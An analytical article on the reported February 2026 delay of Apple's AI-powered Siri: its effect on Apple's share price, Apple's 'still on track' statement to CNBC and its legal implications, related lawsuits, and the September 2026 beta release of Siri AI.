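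A late reaction is plausible. Many fund managers don't trade on a headline within the hour. They may discuss it with colleagues the next morning or wait to hear from analysts, and individual investors may not see it until the evening. Wednesday's trading volume is consistent with this. According to StatMuse, investors traded 51.9 million Apple shares that day, slightly fewer than the average of 56 million over the previous six trading days, and 81.1 million on Thursday. Most of the people who eventually sold had not done so on Wednesday afternoon, although the low volume could equally mean that investors had read the report and didn't care.

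A falling market may also have changed how investors treated old news. An investor who has to sell one of seven technology shares will look for a reason to pick one, and two reasons to pick Apple had emerged within a day. In that case, the Siri report would have worsened Apple's fall on Thursday even though it wasn't enough to cause one on Wednesday. This is probably the best argument for giving Siri a substantial share of the blame, since it fits both the mild first reaction and the much larger loss the next day.

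But it conflicts with how shares usually behave. In MacKinlay's sample, companies with bad earnings news lost about 0.7 percent on announcement day and 0.2 percent the day after, then roughly held steady. MacKinlay attributes the second day's loss largely to companies that had reported after the market closed. The Bloomberg report came out before the close, so the usual pattern would be a larger drop on Wednesday and a smaller one on Thursday, but Apple's larger drop came on Thursday.

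Event studies often use a window of two days or more, partly to catch late news. That would be reasonable here if Siri caused a delayed fall, but the result depends on where the window starts. Apple fell 4.4 percent from Tuesday's close to Thursday's close, a period that includes a gain unrelated to Siri. It fell 6.6 percent from its Wednesday high, which came shortly before or around the time of the report. Starting at the high gives the largest fall of any starting point that day. Both windows also include the FTC letter and the memory news.

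Apple's shares fell another 2.3 percent on Friday, to $255.78, and rose 3.2 percent on Tuesday, after a holiday weekend, to $263.88, still 4.2 percent below Wednesday's close. If investors had sold Apple on Thursday only because they needed cash, bargain hunters should soon have pushed the price most of the way back. They hadn't done so after two trading days, which is a little more evidence that investors had come to value the company less, though that could have been because of memory chips as easily as Siri.

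On timing alone, the Siri report is a less likely cause of Thursday's fall than the FTC letter or the memory news. Investors could already trade on the Siri report in an earlier normal session, when the shares fell about 1 percent. Thursday was their first normal session to trade on the other two. The Siri report could fairly account for anywhere from almost nothing to about 3 percentage points of the 5 percent fall. The top of that range assumes that investors reacted a day late and ignored the other bad news.

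### The Siri delay of March 2025

Apple's shares had also fallen after an earlier Siri delay. The company postponed the smarter Siri on Friday 7 March 2025, and its shares fell 4.9 percent on Monday 10 March, almost exactly as much as in February 2026. Two similar falls are not enough to show that a Siri delay lowers Apple's share price by about 5 percent.

But the whole market fell sharply that Monday. Donald Trump had commented over the weekend on a possible recession, and investors were selling technology shares heavily. investingLive's *Apple delays Siri AI updates. Stock approaches 200 day MA* reported that at one point during trading Apple was down about 4.2 percent, Microsoft 3.5 percent and Alphabet 5.75 percent. The Siri delay concerned only Apple, yet its shares fell less than Alphabet's and only slightly more than Microsoft's.

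The S&P 500 closed 2.7 percent lower. Apple's abnormal return was therefore about −2.2 percent assuming a share beta of 1, −1.5 percent assuming 1.25, and between −1 percent and zero assuming 1.5. At each beta, the unexplained fall was much smaller than in February 2026, when the abnormal return was −3.0 percent assuming a beta of 1.25.

The Siri news was worse in 2025, though. Apple confirmed the delay and moved the features from the coming months to the coming year. According to investingLive, analysts had already revised their forecasts for growth in iPhone sales. In 2026, Bloomberg cited unnamed people on a possible delay of two to six months, and Apple did not change its public deadline. If the 2025 delay lowered Apple's shares by at most about 2 percent, it is hard to see why the 2026 report should have lowered them by 3 percent.

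One answer is that a second delay does more damage than a first, because investors could blame the first on an overambitious schedule but, as Molla argued, saw the second as a sign of poor execution. This is a claim about how investors think, and two days of falling share prices can't confirm it, particularly as both came during wider sell-offs.

### What minute-by-minute prices could settle

Minute-by-minute prices for the two days, combined with the exact time of Bloomberg's first headline, would show the price of Apple's shares just before the news, replacing Munster's estimate with a measurement. They would also show when on Thursday Apple began to fall further than the market. A sudden drop at 10:30, when the FTC issued its press release, would be strong evidence that the letter caused it. If Apple instead fell in step with Dell and HP, memory prices would be the better explanation,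 and a decline that followed the Nasdaq would suggest general selling.

There is a strong case for measuring Apple's share price moves over periods shorter than a day, because the share is heavily traded and its price changes many times a second. A 1 percent drop is well within Apple's normal range for a whole day but stands out if it happens within five minutes of a headline. MacKinlay was unsure in 1997 whether measuring over periods shorter than a day was worth the complications.

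Siri's part in Thursday's fall depends on a delayed reaction to the Bloomberg report, and this is the explanation that finer data would help least to test. Sales by people who had thought about the report overnight would be spread across the day, with no new headline to match them to. A fund manager might have read about Siri on Wednesday, worried about memory prices that evening and sold on Thursday when the market dropped. The record would show the time and price of that sale, but not how much the Siri report, memory prices and the market drop each contributed to it.

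## What Apple told CNBC and what it left open

Apple declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the Siri delay on Wednesday. On Thursday it responded through CNBC. Steve Kovach reported the response on air, and Jennifer Elias included it in an article about Apple's worst day on the stock market since April.

### The wording

MacDailyNews quoted Elias as writing, "Apple told CNBC it is still on track to launch in 2026." In context, "it" is the AI update to Siri. The sentence doesn't quote Apple directly or name a spokesperson, so it is CNBC's account of what Apple said and may not be Apple's exact wording.

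Kovach worded it slightly differently. iDrop News' *Siri's Massive AI Overhaul is Still Coming This Year, Apple Insists* quotes him as telling viewers that, according to Apple, the update would come "as promised by the end of this year." That is a stronger commitment than the one Elias reported. A company can "launch" an update in 2026 by releasing part of it and finishing in 2027, but it can hardly deliver the update "as promised" by the end of the year without releasing all of it. Both versions are in a journalist's words, so the difference could come from CNBC and not from Apple.

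Other outlets soon treated the phrase as a direct quotation. Cult of Mac's *Apple pushes back on reports of another Siri delay* quoted Apple as telling Kovach that Siri was "still on track to launch in 2026". The quoted words are exactly Elias's, so Cult of Mac was probably quoting CNBC. The headline also overstates Apple's response, because Apple had not disputed anything specific in the Bloomberg report.

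MacRumors' *Apple Confirms Revamped Siri is Still Coming in 2026* (2026) said Apple spoke to CNBC because its shares had dropped. Siegler said the same, and heise wrote that Apple had felt compelled to respond. They may well be right, but Apple gave no reason for speaking, and they inferred one from the order of events.

### What would have counted as 2026

When Apple spoke to CNBC, 322 days of 2026 remained. The table compares possible launch dates with Apple's public promise and the March target Bloomberg had reported.

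| Launch | Public promise of 2026 | Reported target of March |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.4, March | kept | met |
| iOS 26.5, May | kept | missed by two months |
| iOS 27, September | kept | missed by six months |
| 31 December | kept | missed by nine months |
| Any time in 2027 | broken | missed by more than nine months |

Apple ruled out only a delay into 2027, the last row of the table. That was some comfort to people who remembered the previous year, when the same features had been expected in the spring, in iOS 18.4, and Apple had put them off until 2026. iDrop News thought the remark would reassure anyone who feared a wait until iOS 27.4, which would mean spring 2027.

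CNBC's reports did not make clear which features Apple meant. iDrop News took Kovach to mean that all the promised improvements would arrive before the end of 2026, and the phrase "as promised" supports that reading, but Apple had not listed them. By then, Apple could also have meant either of two planned versions of Siri. Heise described a plan to release the features announced in 2024 first, using simpler Gemini models that ran on the device and in Apple's own cloud. A full chatbot would follow with iOS 27, using better Gemini models in Google's cloud.

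Apple had never publicly promised the chatbot, which iDrop News calls by its reported code name, Campos, so delaying it until 2027 would not have broken any commitment. It would have been less clear whether Apple had kept its promise if it had released a chatbot on time but left out personal context. Apple could have said that it had launched a new Siri in 2026, but people who had been waiting since 2024 to ask about their mother's flight could have disagreed.

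The same goes for a partial version of a single feature. Cult of Mac mentioned trouble getting Siri to work with App Intents, the system developers use to make their apps' functions available to Siri. Siri's ability to act inside apps could have arrived in 2026 for only Apple's own apps and a handful of others, and CNBC's wording doesn't specify a minimum.

Apple also did not mention countries or languages. The omission mattered because Siri AI came out in English in September and Apple scheduled five more languages for October, according to *Siri AI launches in English this month* (Mendes, 2026). A release only in American English on New Year's Eve would have satisfied Apple's February wording but left a large share of its customers with the old assistant.

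Finally, Apple did not say whether an unfinished version would count as a launch. It had released its first Apple Intelligence features as a beta in 2024, and Gurman had just reported that the company was considering a "preview" label for the personal-data feature.

The gaps limit how much anyone could learn from Apple's answer, but it would be unfair to assume that each one was deliberate. Companies don't normally include a list of languages in a one-line answer to a reporter.

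### A repeated promise or room for another delay

One reading is that Apple was repeating its only official date, and that the deadline it was supposedly missing came from rumors. Cassinelli, in *CNBC: New Siri is “still on track to launch 2026”*, wrote that Apple had only ever confirmed 2026, while the rumors about iOS 26.4 "became accepted as fact – even to me, to be honest." MacRumors also concluded that "there's no actual delay yet", since Apple had until December to deliver what it had promised in the summer of 2025.

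That is correct about the 2026 promise but less so about the whole history, because Apple had first led customers to expect the features by about June 2025 and then delayed them to 2026. "Rumor" is also too weak a word for the iOS 26.4 date. If Gurman's sources were right, Apple itself was planning on March, and outsiders were wrong only to treat that plan as a promise.

Heise was more suspicious of the same remark. It noted that Apple's answer was brief and that iOS 27, due in September, would also arrive in 2026. It wrote that with this answer Apple was "keeping the door open to delay the innovations again", but added that nobody knew whether that would happen.

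Apple certainly had room for delay, but it had had that room since June 2025, when Greg Joswiak agreed that the features would come in 2026. Its February answer did not change this. Heise's claim about the effect of the answer is better supported than its claim about the purpose, for which there is no evidence either way.

Neither reading of Apple's statement conflicts with the Bloomberg report, because Apple could miss an internal target in March and still keep its public promise for 2026. 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple had neither denied nor officially commented on the claim that its internal work was behind schedule. Apple did not refute Gurman's report or confirm the delay, although some people wrote that it had done one or the other.

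Apple's failure to deny the report is only weak evidence that it was true. If the smarter Siri had still been due in March, Apple could have said so and perhaps calmed its shareholders. But Apple had not named a month for these features at any point since announcing them, and a company that avoids naming release dates in advance would have given the same answer whether or not the release was delayed. Gurman's detailed reporting and track record are still better evidence for the delay.

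Cassinelli and heise differ mainly over what to measure a delay against. A customer deciding whether to buy an iPhone for its Siri features had only Apple's promise to rely on, and that had not changed. The internal schedule was more useful to an investor judging whether Apple's engineers could make the features work, and Apple had told CNBC almost nothing on that question. Siegler, who had described the gap between the official date and the leaked ones before Apple spoke, added on 13 February that Apple's answer was "exactly the framing I described above". Siegler thought it showed again how much the leaks were hurting the company.

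### What US law requires of such an answer

American companies don't generally have to respond to press reports about their plans. The main rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if that makes what the company did say misleading.

The US Supreme Court explained how this applies to rumors in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that such denials could be unlawful even before the companies had agreed on a price. But it added that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5" and that "no comment" usually amounts to silence. Apple's refusal to comment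 to Bloomberg on Wednesday was therefore its safest answer.

Once a company speaks, it risks telling a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

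A shareholder could argue that Apple told CNBC a half-truth, because "still on track", in reply to a report of a delay, suggests that there is no delay. Apple could answer that it had mentioned only the year, and that the reported delay was already widely covered on financial news sites. The coverage matters because, under *Basic*, an omitted fact is material only if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The shareholder's best reply is that investors had only an anonymous account, which Apple alone could have confirmed. Still, a claim about March would be hard to win with a statement that mentions only 2026.

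The missing quotation marks would also make it harder to sue Apple over the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. Apple had that authority over what it told CNBC, but not over how Elias or Kovach phrased it. Plaintiffs whose case depended on the word "launch" would first have to show that Apple had used it.

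The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies extra protection from private investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as predictions and management's plans for its products. It does not limit government enforcement. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches a meaningful warning about what could go wrong. Without a warning, the company is still protected unless the investor proves that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

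In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court whose territory includes California, where Apple is based, treated "on track" as part of a forecast. Tesla had said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, and then missed the target by a wide margin. The court ruled for Tesla, even though "on track" sounds like a claim about the present, which the act wouldn't cover.

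Under these rules, Apple would have been in serious legal trouble if the people who answered CNBC had known that the features could not arrive in 2026. If they expected a September release, the statement was true and probably legally safe. Investors could therefore take it as some assurance that the features would arrive in 2026, but not that they would arrive by spring.

### The share price after Apple spoke

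Apple probably answered before the market closed on Thursday, though the evidence is indirect. Kovach began his on-air report with "Yesterday, around this time, we got that Bloomberg report", and Bloomberg had published it by 2:53 pm New York time. That suggests Kovach was on air about an hour before the 4 pm close, but "around" could also mean a time after it. 9to5Mac's article about the confirmation describes the shares as "plummeting today", which is also consistent with the market still being open. Elias's article came later, at least in the version MacDailyNews quoted, which begins with Apple having "just wrapped up" its worst day since April.

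If Kovach did speak in the last hour, Apple's answer came too late to prevent most of the fall. The shares closed at $261.73, $1.55 above the day's low of $260.18, having regained about a tenth of what they had lost at the worst point. Some of that gain could have been relief at Apple's answer, but shares often recover a little after a steep drop, and the daily figures don't show whether the low came before or after Kovach's report.

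The shares slipped another 0.5 percent in after-hours trading that evening, according to *Apple Stock Posts Worst Day In 10 Months On AI Setback* (Malik, 2026). Such trading is thin, but anyone who followed the company could have seen the CNBC report by then.

Apple's shares fell another 2.3 percent on Friday 13 February, to $255.78, cutting its market value by a further $87 billion. That brought the two-day loss to 7.2 percent, or about $290 billion, since the market closed on Wednesday. TechSpot put the two-day fall at nearly 7 percent.

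Friday's fall shows that Apple's answer did not bring back enough buyers to lift the price. It doesn't show that investors disbelieved the answer or that it made things worse, since the shares might have fallen as far or further without it. TechSpot named the FTC letter as the latest catalyst for the selling, with the Siri delay as another factor, and Apple had told CNBC nothing about its news app that would have eased worries about the letter. Memory chip prices had not fallen overnight either.

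Even if every investor had believed Apple's statement, its effect on the share price would have been hard to detect. Suppose investors had seen a one-in-five chance of the smarter Siri slipping by another full year, and Apple's answer eliminated that risk. If AI is eventually worth the $75 to $100 a share that Dan Ives predicted, a year's delay costs about $7 to $9 a share at a discount rate of 10 percent, so eliminating a one-in-five chance of it would be worth roughly $1.40 to $1.80 a share. That is at most 0.7 percent of Thursday's closing price, less than half of Apple's ordinary daily move. Investors who were already certain of a 2026 release would have had no reason to pay more.

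Anyone who holds Friday's fall against Apple's answer would also have to give it credit for the 3.2 percent rise on the following Tuesday.

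## Why commentators doubted the 2026 date, and the case for trusting it

By February 2026, longtime Siri commentators were suspicious of any release date. Sparks (2026), in *Good Grief!, Siri*, compared the wait to Charlie Brown running to kick a football and noticing at the last minute that Lucy is holding it. Sparks was expressing suspicion more than arguing for it, but other writers gave reasons.

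### The doubters' arguments

The simplest reason for doubt was Apple's record of delays. Siegler counted about half a dozen reports of Siri delays in a few years and wrote that, after 15 years of promises, nobody would have had reason to believe Apple this time if it hadn't turned to Google for help. iDrop News' *Siri 2.0* noted that Mark Gurman had given a similar warning almost exactly a year earlier about features expected in iOS 18.4. Apple confirmed that delay within weeks.

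Such counts of delays mix public dates with internal ones. Apple's public timetable had slipped once, in March 2025. Its internal targets had slipped several times by June 2025, according to a Gurman report that 9to5Mac summarized. The internal slips were more worrying because they suggested that Apple's own engineers couldn't predict when the software would work.

Some people on social media asked how Apple could delay something it had never announced for March. Matt Birchler replied that companies plan and delay internal products all the time, whatever they have told customers, and that Apple had advertised these features for 2024 (collected in Tsai, 2026, *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed*).

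The faults had also come to light late. Gurman reported them less than two weeks before the week of 23 February, which he had earlier named for the first test version of iOS 26.4. Gruber reasoned that features due in that update should already be in good shape inside Apple, and that if they weren't, it was hard to see how they could be ready in time. A release in iOS 26.5 or later would come close to Apple's June conference, when the company would turn to iOS 27. Gruber concluded that something "still seems rotten."

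This is a strong argument against a March release and a fairly strong one against May, but a much weaker one against 2026, because Apple's next chance to release the new Siri after the June conference was iOS 27 in September.

In March 2025, however, Bloomberg reported that some people in Apple's AI division thought the underpinnings of a new Siri would not arrive until 2026 and the promised features not until 2027, according to the summary in the National Pension Service's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a lawsuit by Apple shareholders. Their estimate was old by February 2026, since they gave it ten months before Apple announced its agreement with Google. But it came from inside the company and put the features beyond Apple's deadline.

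Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac suggested that if the simpler Siri features were running late, the more ambitious chatbot Apple was reportedly planning for iOS 27 might be late too. That is plausible if the same engineers had to finish the features before starting the chatbot. But a late chatbot would have threatened the 2026 promise only if Apple had decided to release the simpler features as part of the chatbot.

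Reece (2026) blamed Apple's old processes and release cycles, and did not see how the company could compete in AI without changing them. OpenAI, by contrast, was releasing major new features several times a month. Apple's release calendar made delays worse, since a feature that missed one update usually had to wait for the next. But it also gave Apple a natural deadline in September, more than three months before the end of the year.

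Siegler came closest to predicting failure. He had been getting excited about the new Siri, mainly because of the Google partnership, but after the Bloomberg report he was "no longer sure they'll actually be able to" fix it. The main selling point in June 2024 had been that Siri could find a podcast or a flight in the user's own data, and Apple would now take at least two years to deliver that, even with Google's help.

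### The case for trusting it

The report that had caused the alarm also contained the best evidence for the 2026 date. Even if the features came only with iOS 27, the latest release Gurman mentioned, Apple could still meet its 2026 goal with more than three months to spare, as nextpit (2026) pointed out. Siegler also conceded that Apple would normally have had some time left, as the year was only two months old.

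A September release would even have had advantages. In the top comment under Mayo's article, reader James Franklin argued that a June announcement had made the most sense ever since the Google agreement. Developers and early adopters could then try the new Siri over the summer, and Apple would have another three and a half months to polish it.

The ten months left in 2026 were not enough reason to trust the date. Apple had failed to finish the features in the nine months between announcing and postponing them, and had still not finished them eleven months later. Anyone who trusted the date needed a reason to think the next ten months would go better.

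The obvious reason to trust the 2026 date was Gemini. Siegler, despite his doubts, called outsourcing the AI work to Google the correct decision. In late March, The Information reported that Google had given Apple "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centers, according to an update in Tsai's collection. Apple could use that access for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one on specific tasks. The smaller models could run on an iPhone without an internet connection. That would help with one of Apple's particular difficulties, because a model on the phone can use private messages without sending them anywhere.

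Several of the faults Gurman described, such as cutting off fast talkers and passing requests to ChatGPT unnecessarily, could have come from the software that connects the model to the rest of the phone, so a better model might not fix them. Stuff's *If you thought the Gemini deal would solve Apple’s Siri woes* told readers who had hoped Google would fix Siri to "think again". Gizmodo, which put the price of Google's model at $1 billion a year, wondered whether the model itself might be at fault. It added that customers probably wouldn't blame Google if Apple failed to produce a good Siri.

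Apple's defenders could also say that a late Siri is better than a faulty one. Robby Walker, the senior director then in charge of Siri, told his staff in March 2025 that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. Gurman reported the remark, and Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, found it the most striking part of the story. Walker said competitors might have released such features anyway, but that Apple wanted something users could "really count on".

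At an 80 percent success rate, someone who made five such requests a day would see about one fail. At two-thirds, the average would be more than one and a half. That is too many for an assistant that can send things on the user's behalf, so Apple was probably right to hold the features back at that stage.

But this argument justifies the delay more than it supports the date. A company that puts reliability ahead of its deadlines, as Apple's executives had said they did in 2025, will miss a deadline if the software still isn't reliable. If Siri had been failing one request in five in December 2026, that priority would have been a reason to break the promise.

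### Gene Munster's view and the writers' interests

Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management was optimistic about Apple's AI but said little about the date. He argued in a post on X that investors expected little from Apple Intelligence, but wrote that it "continues to hold optionality value" for them. He meant that Apple's shares work partly like an option, a contract that can pay off handsomely but costs its owner little if it comes to nothing. If the share price includes hardly any profit from AI, a delay would not lower it much, and a good Siri would be a bonus. Gairola reported that Munster believed Apple would "eventually get it right" and become a key beneficiary of personalized AI.

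Munster's "eventually" did not mean "by December", so he could have been right about Apple's long-term prospects even if the new Siri had arrived in 2027. He wrote on Wednesday, when the shares were down 1.2 percent after the report, before Thursday's 5 percent fall. His view still holds if memory prices and the wider market caused most of Thursday's loss, but if Siri caused much of it, investors had expected more from Siri than he thought.

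Munster, a managing partner of an investment firm, had the most obvious professional interest in how investors saw Apple. Gairola does not say whether the firm owned Apple shares, so it is unclear whether Munster stood to gain from a higher price. Dan Ives, the other optimist about Apple's AI, also worked for a securities firm. Their jobs are a reason to look for evidence beyond their confidence, though working in finance doesn't make either forecast wrong.

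Siegler, Gruber, Sparks, Reece and Mayo did not mention owning Apple shares in their posts, though they may own some. Some of them earn income that depends on people being interested in Apple. Sparks writes about getting more out of Apple products, and 9to5Mac earns commissions on links to things its readers buy. Bad news about Siri draws readers as well as good news does.

### The settlement over iPhone advertising

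In March 2025, Peter Landsheft filed the first of two lawsuits over Apple's earlier promises about Siri. He sued on behalf of iPhone buyers, who said Apple had advertised Siri features that did not yet exist. Seven related cases joined his in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Apple replied that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had made clear from the start that features would arrive over time, according to Berg (2026), in *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*.

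The advertising industry's own watchdog, the National Advertising Division, reviewed Apple's website and found in April 2025 that Apple had described the new Siri functions below the words "Available now". It concluded that this reasonably conveyed that the functions came with the iPhone 16, which they did not. The watchdog's decisions are not binding, but this was an outside body's conclusion about how Apple had presented the functions to customers, and the consumers' lawyers quoted it in their amended complaint.

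Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. The parties reached an agreement in December 2025, and the terms became public on 5 May 2026, when the plaintiffs asked the court to approve them. In a statement to MacRumors, quoted in *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*, Apple said it had settled claims about "two additional features" to "stay focused on doing what we do best".

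The settlement covers US buyers of any iPhone 16 model, the iPhone 15 Pro or the iPhone 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. That is about 37 million phones, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*. The plaintiffs' survey suggested that the advertised Siri features had added 5.5 percent to what people paid. At an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion in total. The settlement is 11 percent of that total.

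Claimants were to receive $25 for each phone, or as much as $95 if few people applied. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the lawyers expected to pay at least $61 per phone, which happens to equal the survey's estimate of the overpayment. Lawyers' fees and expenses could take up to $70.6 million of the fund, leaving $179 million. That would pay $61 each for about 2.9 million phones, so the lawyers apparently expected claims for no more than 8 percent of the phones covered.

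The court's approval of the Siri settlement in July 2026 was preliminary, although Miller (2026), in *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid*, made it sound more final. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July, Judge Noël Wise found the terms reasonable enough to put to the iPhone buyers. Five plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth far more than others', but the judge disagreed, reasoning that the promised Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone. The court first set the final hearing for 29 September 2027, then moved it up to 24 February 2027. Apple's customers will not receive any money until months after the hearing.

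The court wrote in its order that it "does not make any determination as to the merits of this case" and that preliminary approval is not a finding of liability. The size of the payment doesn't settle the merits either, because both sides had reason to avoid a trial when courts had hardly considered how to measure the harm from advertising an AI feature too early. Apple also argued that buyers lose their claim to damages once the feature arrives, citing a 2013 case in which a Hewlett-Packard software update had that effect. No judge ruled on that defense, but it would have given Apple a legal reason, as well as commercial ones, to finish the features.

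### The shareholder suit

Apple shareholders brought a separate case, National Pension Service v. Apple, which began as Tucker v. Apple and related suits. The lead plaintiff, South Korea's public pension fund, has a direct financial interest because it seeks compensation for losses on Apple shares. In its complaint of 28 January 2026, the fund accuses Apple and several executives, including Tim Cook and Craig Federighi, of misleading investors about Siri and about Apple's compliance with a court order on its App Store.

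The complaint says that Apple "barely had a functional prototype" when it promoted the new Siri features. Elsewhere it makes the stronger claim that Apple had no functional model at all. It draws on press reports and an unnamed former engineer. One of those reports, by The Information, said that the June 2024 demonstrations surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of the features. The report also said that Apple had successfully tested only the colored ribbon of light that appears around the screen when Siri is active.

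The former engineer joined the work in September 2024, three months after the announcement, and learned that the software was only a proof of concept. The team first tested it on phones around December 2024 or January 2025. Some features worked one day and failed the next. After trying it, the engineer said, Apple's leaders decided they could not release it in that state.

In his 2025 interview, Federighi said instead that a first version was working when Apple prepared the conference but never became good enough to release. He is a defendant, so he has an interest in that account, as the pension fund has in its own. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because someone demonstrating a prototype that can perform a few requests could call it "working" while the engineer who has to make it handle every user's messages calls it "barely functional".

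The engineer's dates could matter more than the argument about June 2024. On 30 January 2025, Cook told investors that the improved Siri would be "coming over the next several months". Based on the engineer's account, Apple's leaders may already have decided to delay it by then. If so, Cook's statement would be harder to defend than the original announcement. But the engineer gave only approximate dates, and no court has tested the account.

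On 25 February 2026, thirteen days after its statement to CNBC, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to a Reuters report quoted in Mendes's *Apple asks court to dismiss proposed class action*, Apple argued that nothing proved it knew, when it discussed AI in June 2024, that the two advanced Siri features would take longer than expected. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* reported that Apple also said the fund was taking "a massive and unsupported leap" by blaming fraud for temporary falls in the share price.

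The judge, again Noël Wise, does not appear to have ruled. *Apple, Inc*, a page by the fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, says that both sides have finished their written arguments and lists no decision. Even a ruling for the shareholders at this stage would not establish that Apple deceived anyone, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

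Neither case covers Apple's February 2026 statement to CNBC. The settlement concerns phones sold up to 29 March 2025, and the shareholder suit concerns people who bought shares up to 1 May 2025. By the time of the statement, Apple had rebuilt Siri's architecture and was using Google's technology, so what it knew about the first version in 2024 is weak evidence of whether the new one could be ready by the end of 2026.

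The shareholders' allegations, if proved, would be a good reason to trust Apple's dates less, because they would show that the company kept promoting a product its own leaders knew was not ready. But the lawsuits also gave Apple a reason to be careful in February 2026. It was already defending itself against a fraud claim over one Siri date, and announcing a second date that its executives knew to be false would have given the plaintiffs new evidence.

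## Whether Apple kept its promise

Apple released the smarter Siri on 14 September 2026 as part of Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27. That was 214 days after its statement to CNBC. Going by the wording CNBC reported, Apple kept its promise. But the software was a beta, it worked only in English at first, and iPhone owners in the European Union could not use it.

### The spring updates

Neither iOS 26.4 nor iOS 26.5 brought the smarter Siri, judging by later press coverage. *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024* (Bonifacic, 2026), an Engadget report, said Apple had "resurrected" its AI-powered assistant at its conference on 8 June. *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), a review for MacStories, a site that covers Apple, called Siri AI the main feature of iOS 27, the release that followed, and said Apple was finally shipping it "after a two-year delay." Neither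 description would make much sense if iPhone users had already received personal context or the new in-app actions in March or May.

Gurman had also reported in February that Apple was testing a web search tool and custom image generation on both spring updates. These features seem to have been delayed too. In September Apple presented web answers as part of Siri AI and described its image generator, Image Playground, as "all-new". Apple could have released a simpler version of either feature earlier, so this is weaker evidence than the journalists' accounts of Siri itself.

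### The June presentation and Rockwell's explanation

Apple presented Siri AI at its developer conference on 8 June. It is fair to count this as the Siri promised in 2024, because it contains all three of the promised features and Bonifacic's headline identifies it with the 2024 Siri. Associated Press' *Apple unveils an upgraded Siri voice assistant with new AI features* (2026) also treated it as an upgrade. Apple called it "an entirely new version of Siri" in the announcement reprinted as MacDailyNews' *Apple introduces Siri AI, a remarkably more capable and personal assistant* (2026). If it were a completely different product, one could argue that Apple had never delivered what it announced in 2024.

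After the presentation, Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri the year before, told journalists that the wait had been long because Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). This fits what Craig Federighi had said in 2025 about abandoning a first version of the architecture for a second.

The rebuilding better explains why Apple missed 2025 than why it missed March 2026. Gurman reported in February that the new Siri already ran on an architecture known internally as Linwood. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes MacRumors' Juli Clover, who wrote that in September someone examining the software for Apple's HomePod speaker found the system behind Siri AI under the same name. Apple therefore seems to have spent the last six months finishing a design it already had. But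 engineers can replace much of a project without renaming it, so the shared name doesn't show how much changed.

Developers could test Siri AI from June, and other volunteers from July, a timetable that James Franklin, the 9to5Mac reader, had recommended in February. In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci (2026) found the new Siri "dramatically better" at typical Siri tasks after a month, but complained of technical problems and missing support for other companies' apps. If the software still had these problems in July, a March release would probably have gone badly.

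### What Apple released in September

Five days before the release, Apple confirmed that Siri AI would still be in beta when it launched publicly and would have daily usage limits, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). On 14 September, Siri AI began "rolling out as a beta in English" on the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset (Apple, 2026).

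People who installed iOS 27 had to join a waitlist to get the new Siri. iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and newer, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026). Many customers therefore got the new operating system without its main feature.

The hardware limit did not narrow Apple's original promise, because Apple Intelligence had required at least an iPhone 15 Pro since 2024, and the phones covered by the $250 million settlement are all recent enough to run Siri AI. Their American owners could finally use the features Apple had advertised, but someone who bought an eligible phone on the day of the June 2024 announcement had waited 27 months, longer than many people keep a phone.

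The waitlist lasted about seven weeks. *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that in early November Apple changed a support document to say that Siri AI starts downloading as soon as a user turns it on, though waitlists may return when demand is high. AppleInsider's staff tried it on 6 November and got access immediately, according to *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (AppleInsider, 2026). The option in the iPhone's settings was still called "Try Siri AI (Beta)".

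Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri with iOS 27.2 on 27 October, meeting the October date it had announced in September. Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese were due by the end of the year, according to the press release reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI now speaks French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2026). The October promise was much easier to keep than the one Apple made in June 2024, because Apple made it only a month ahead.

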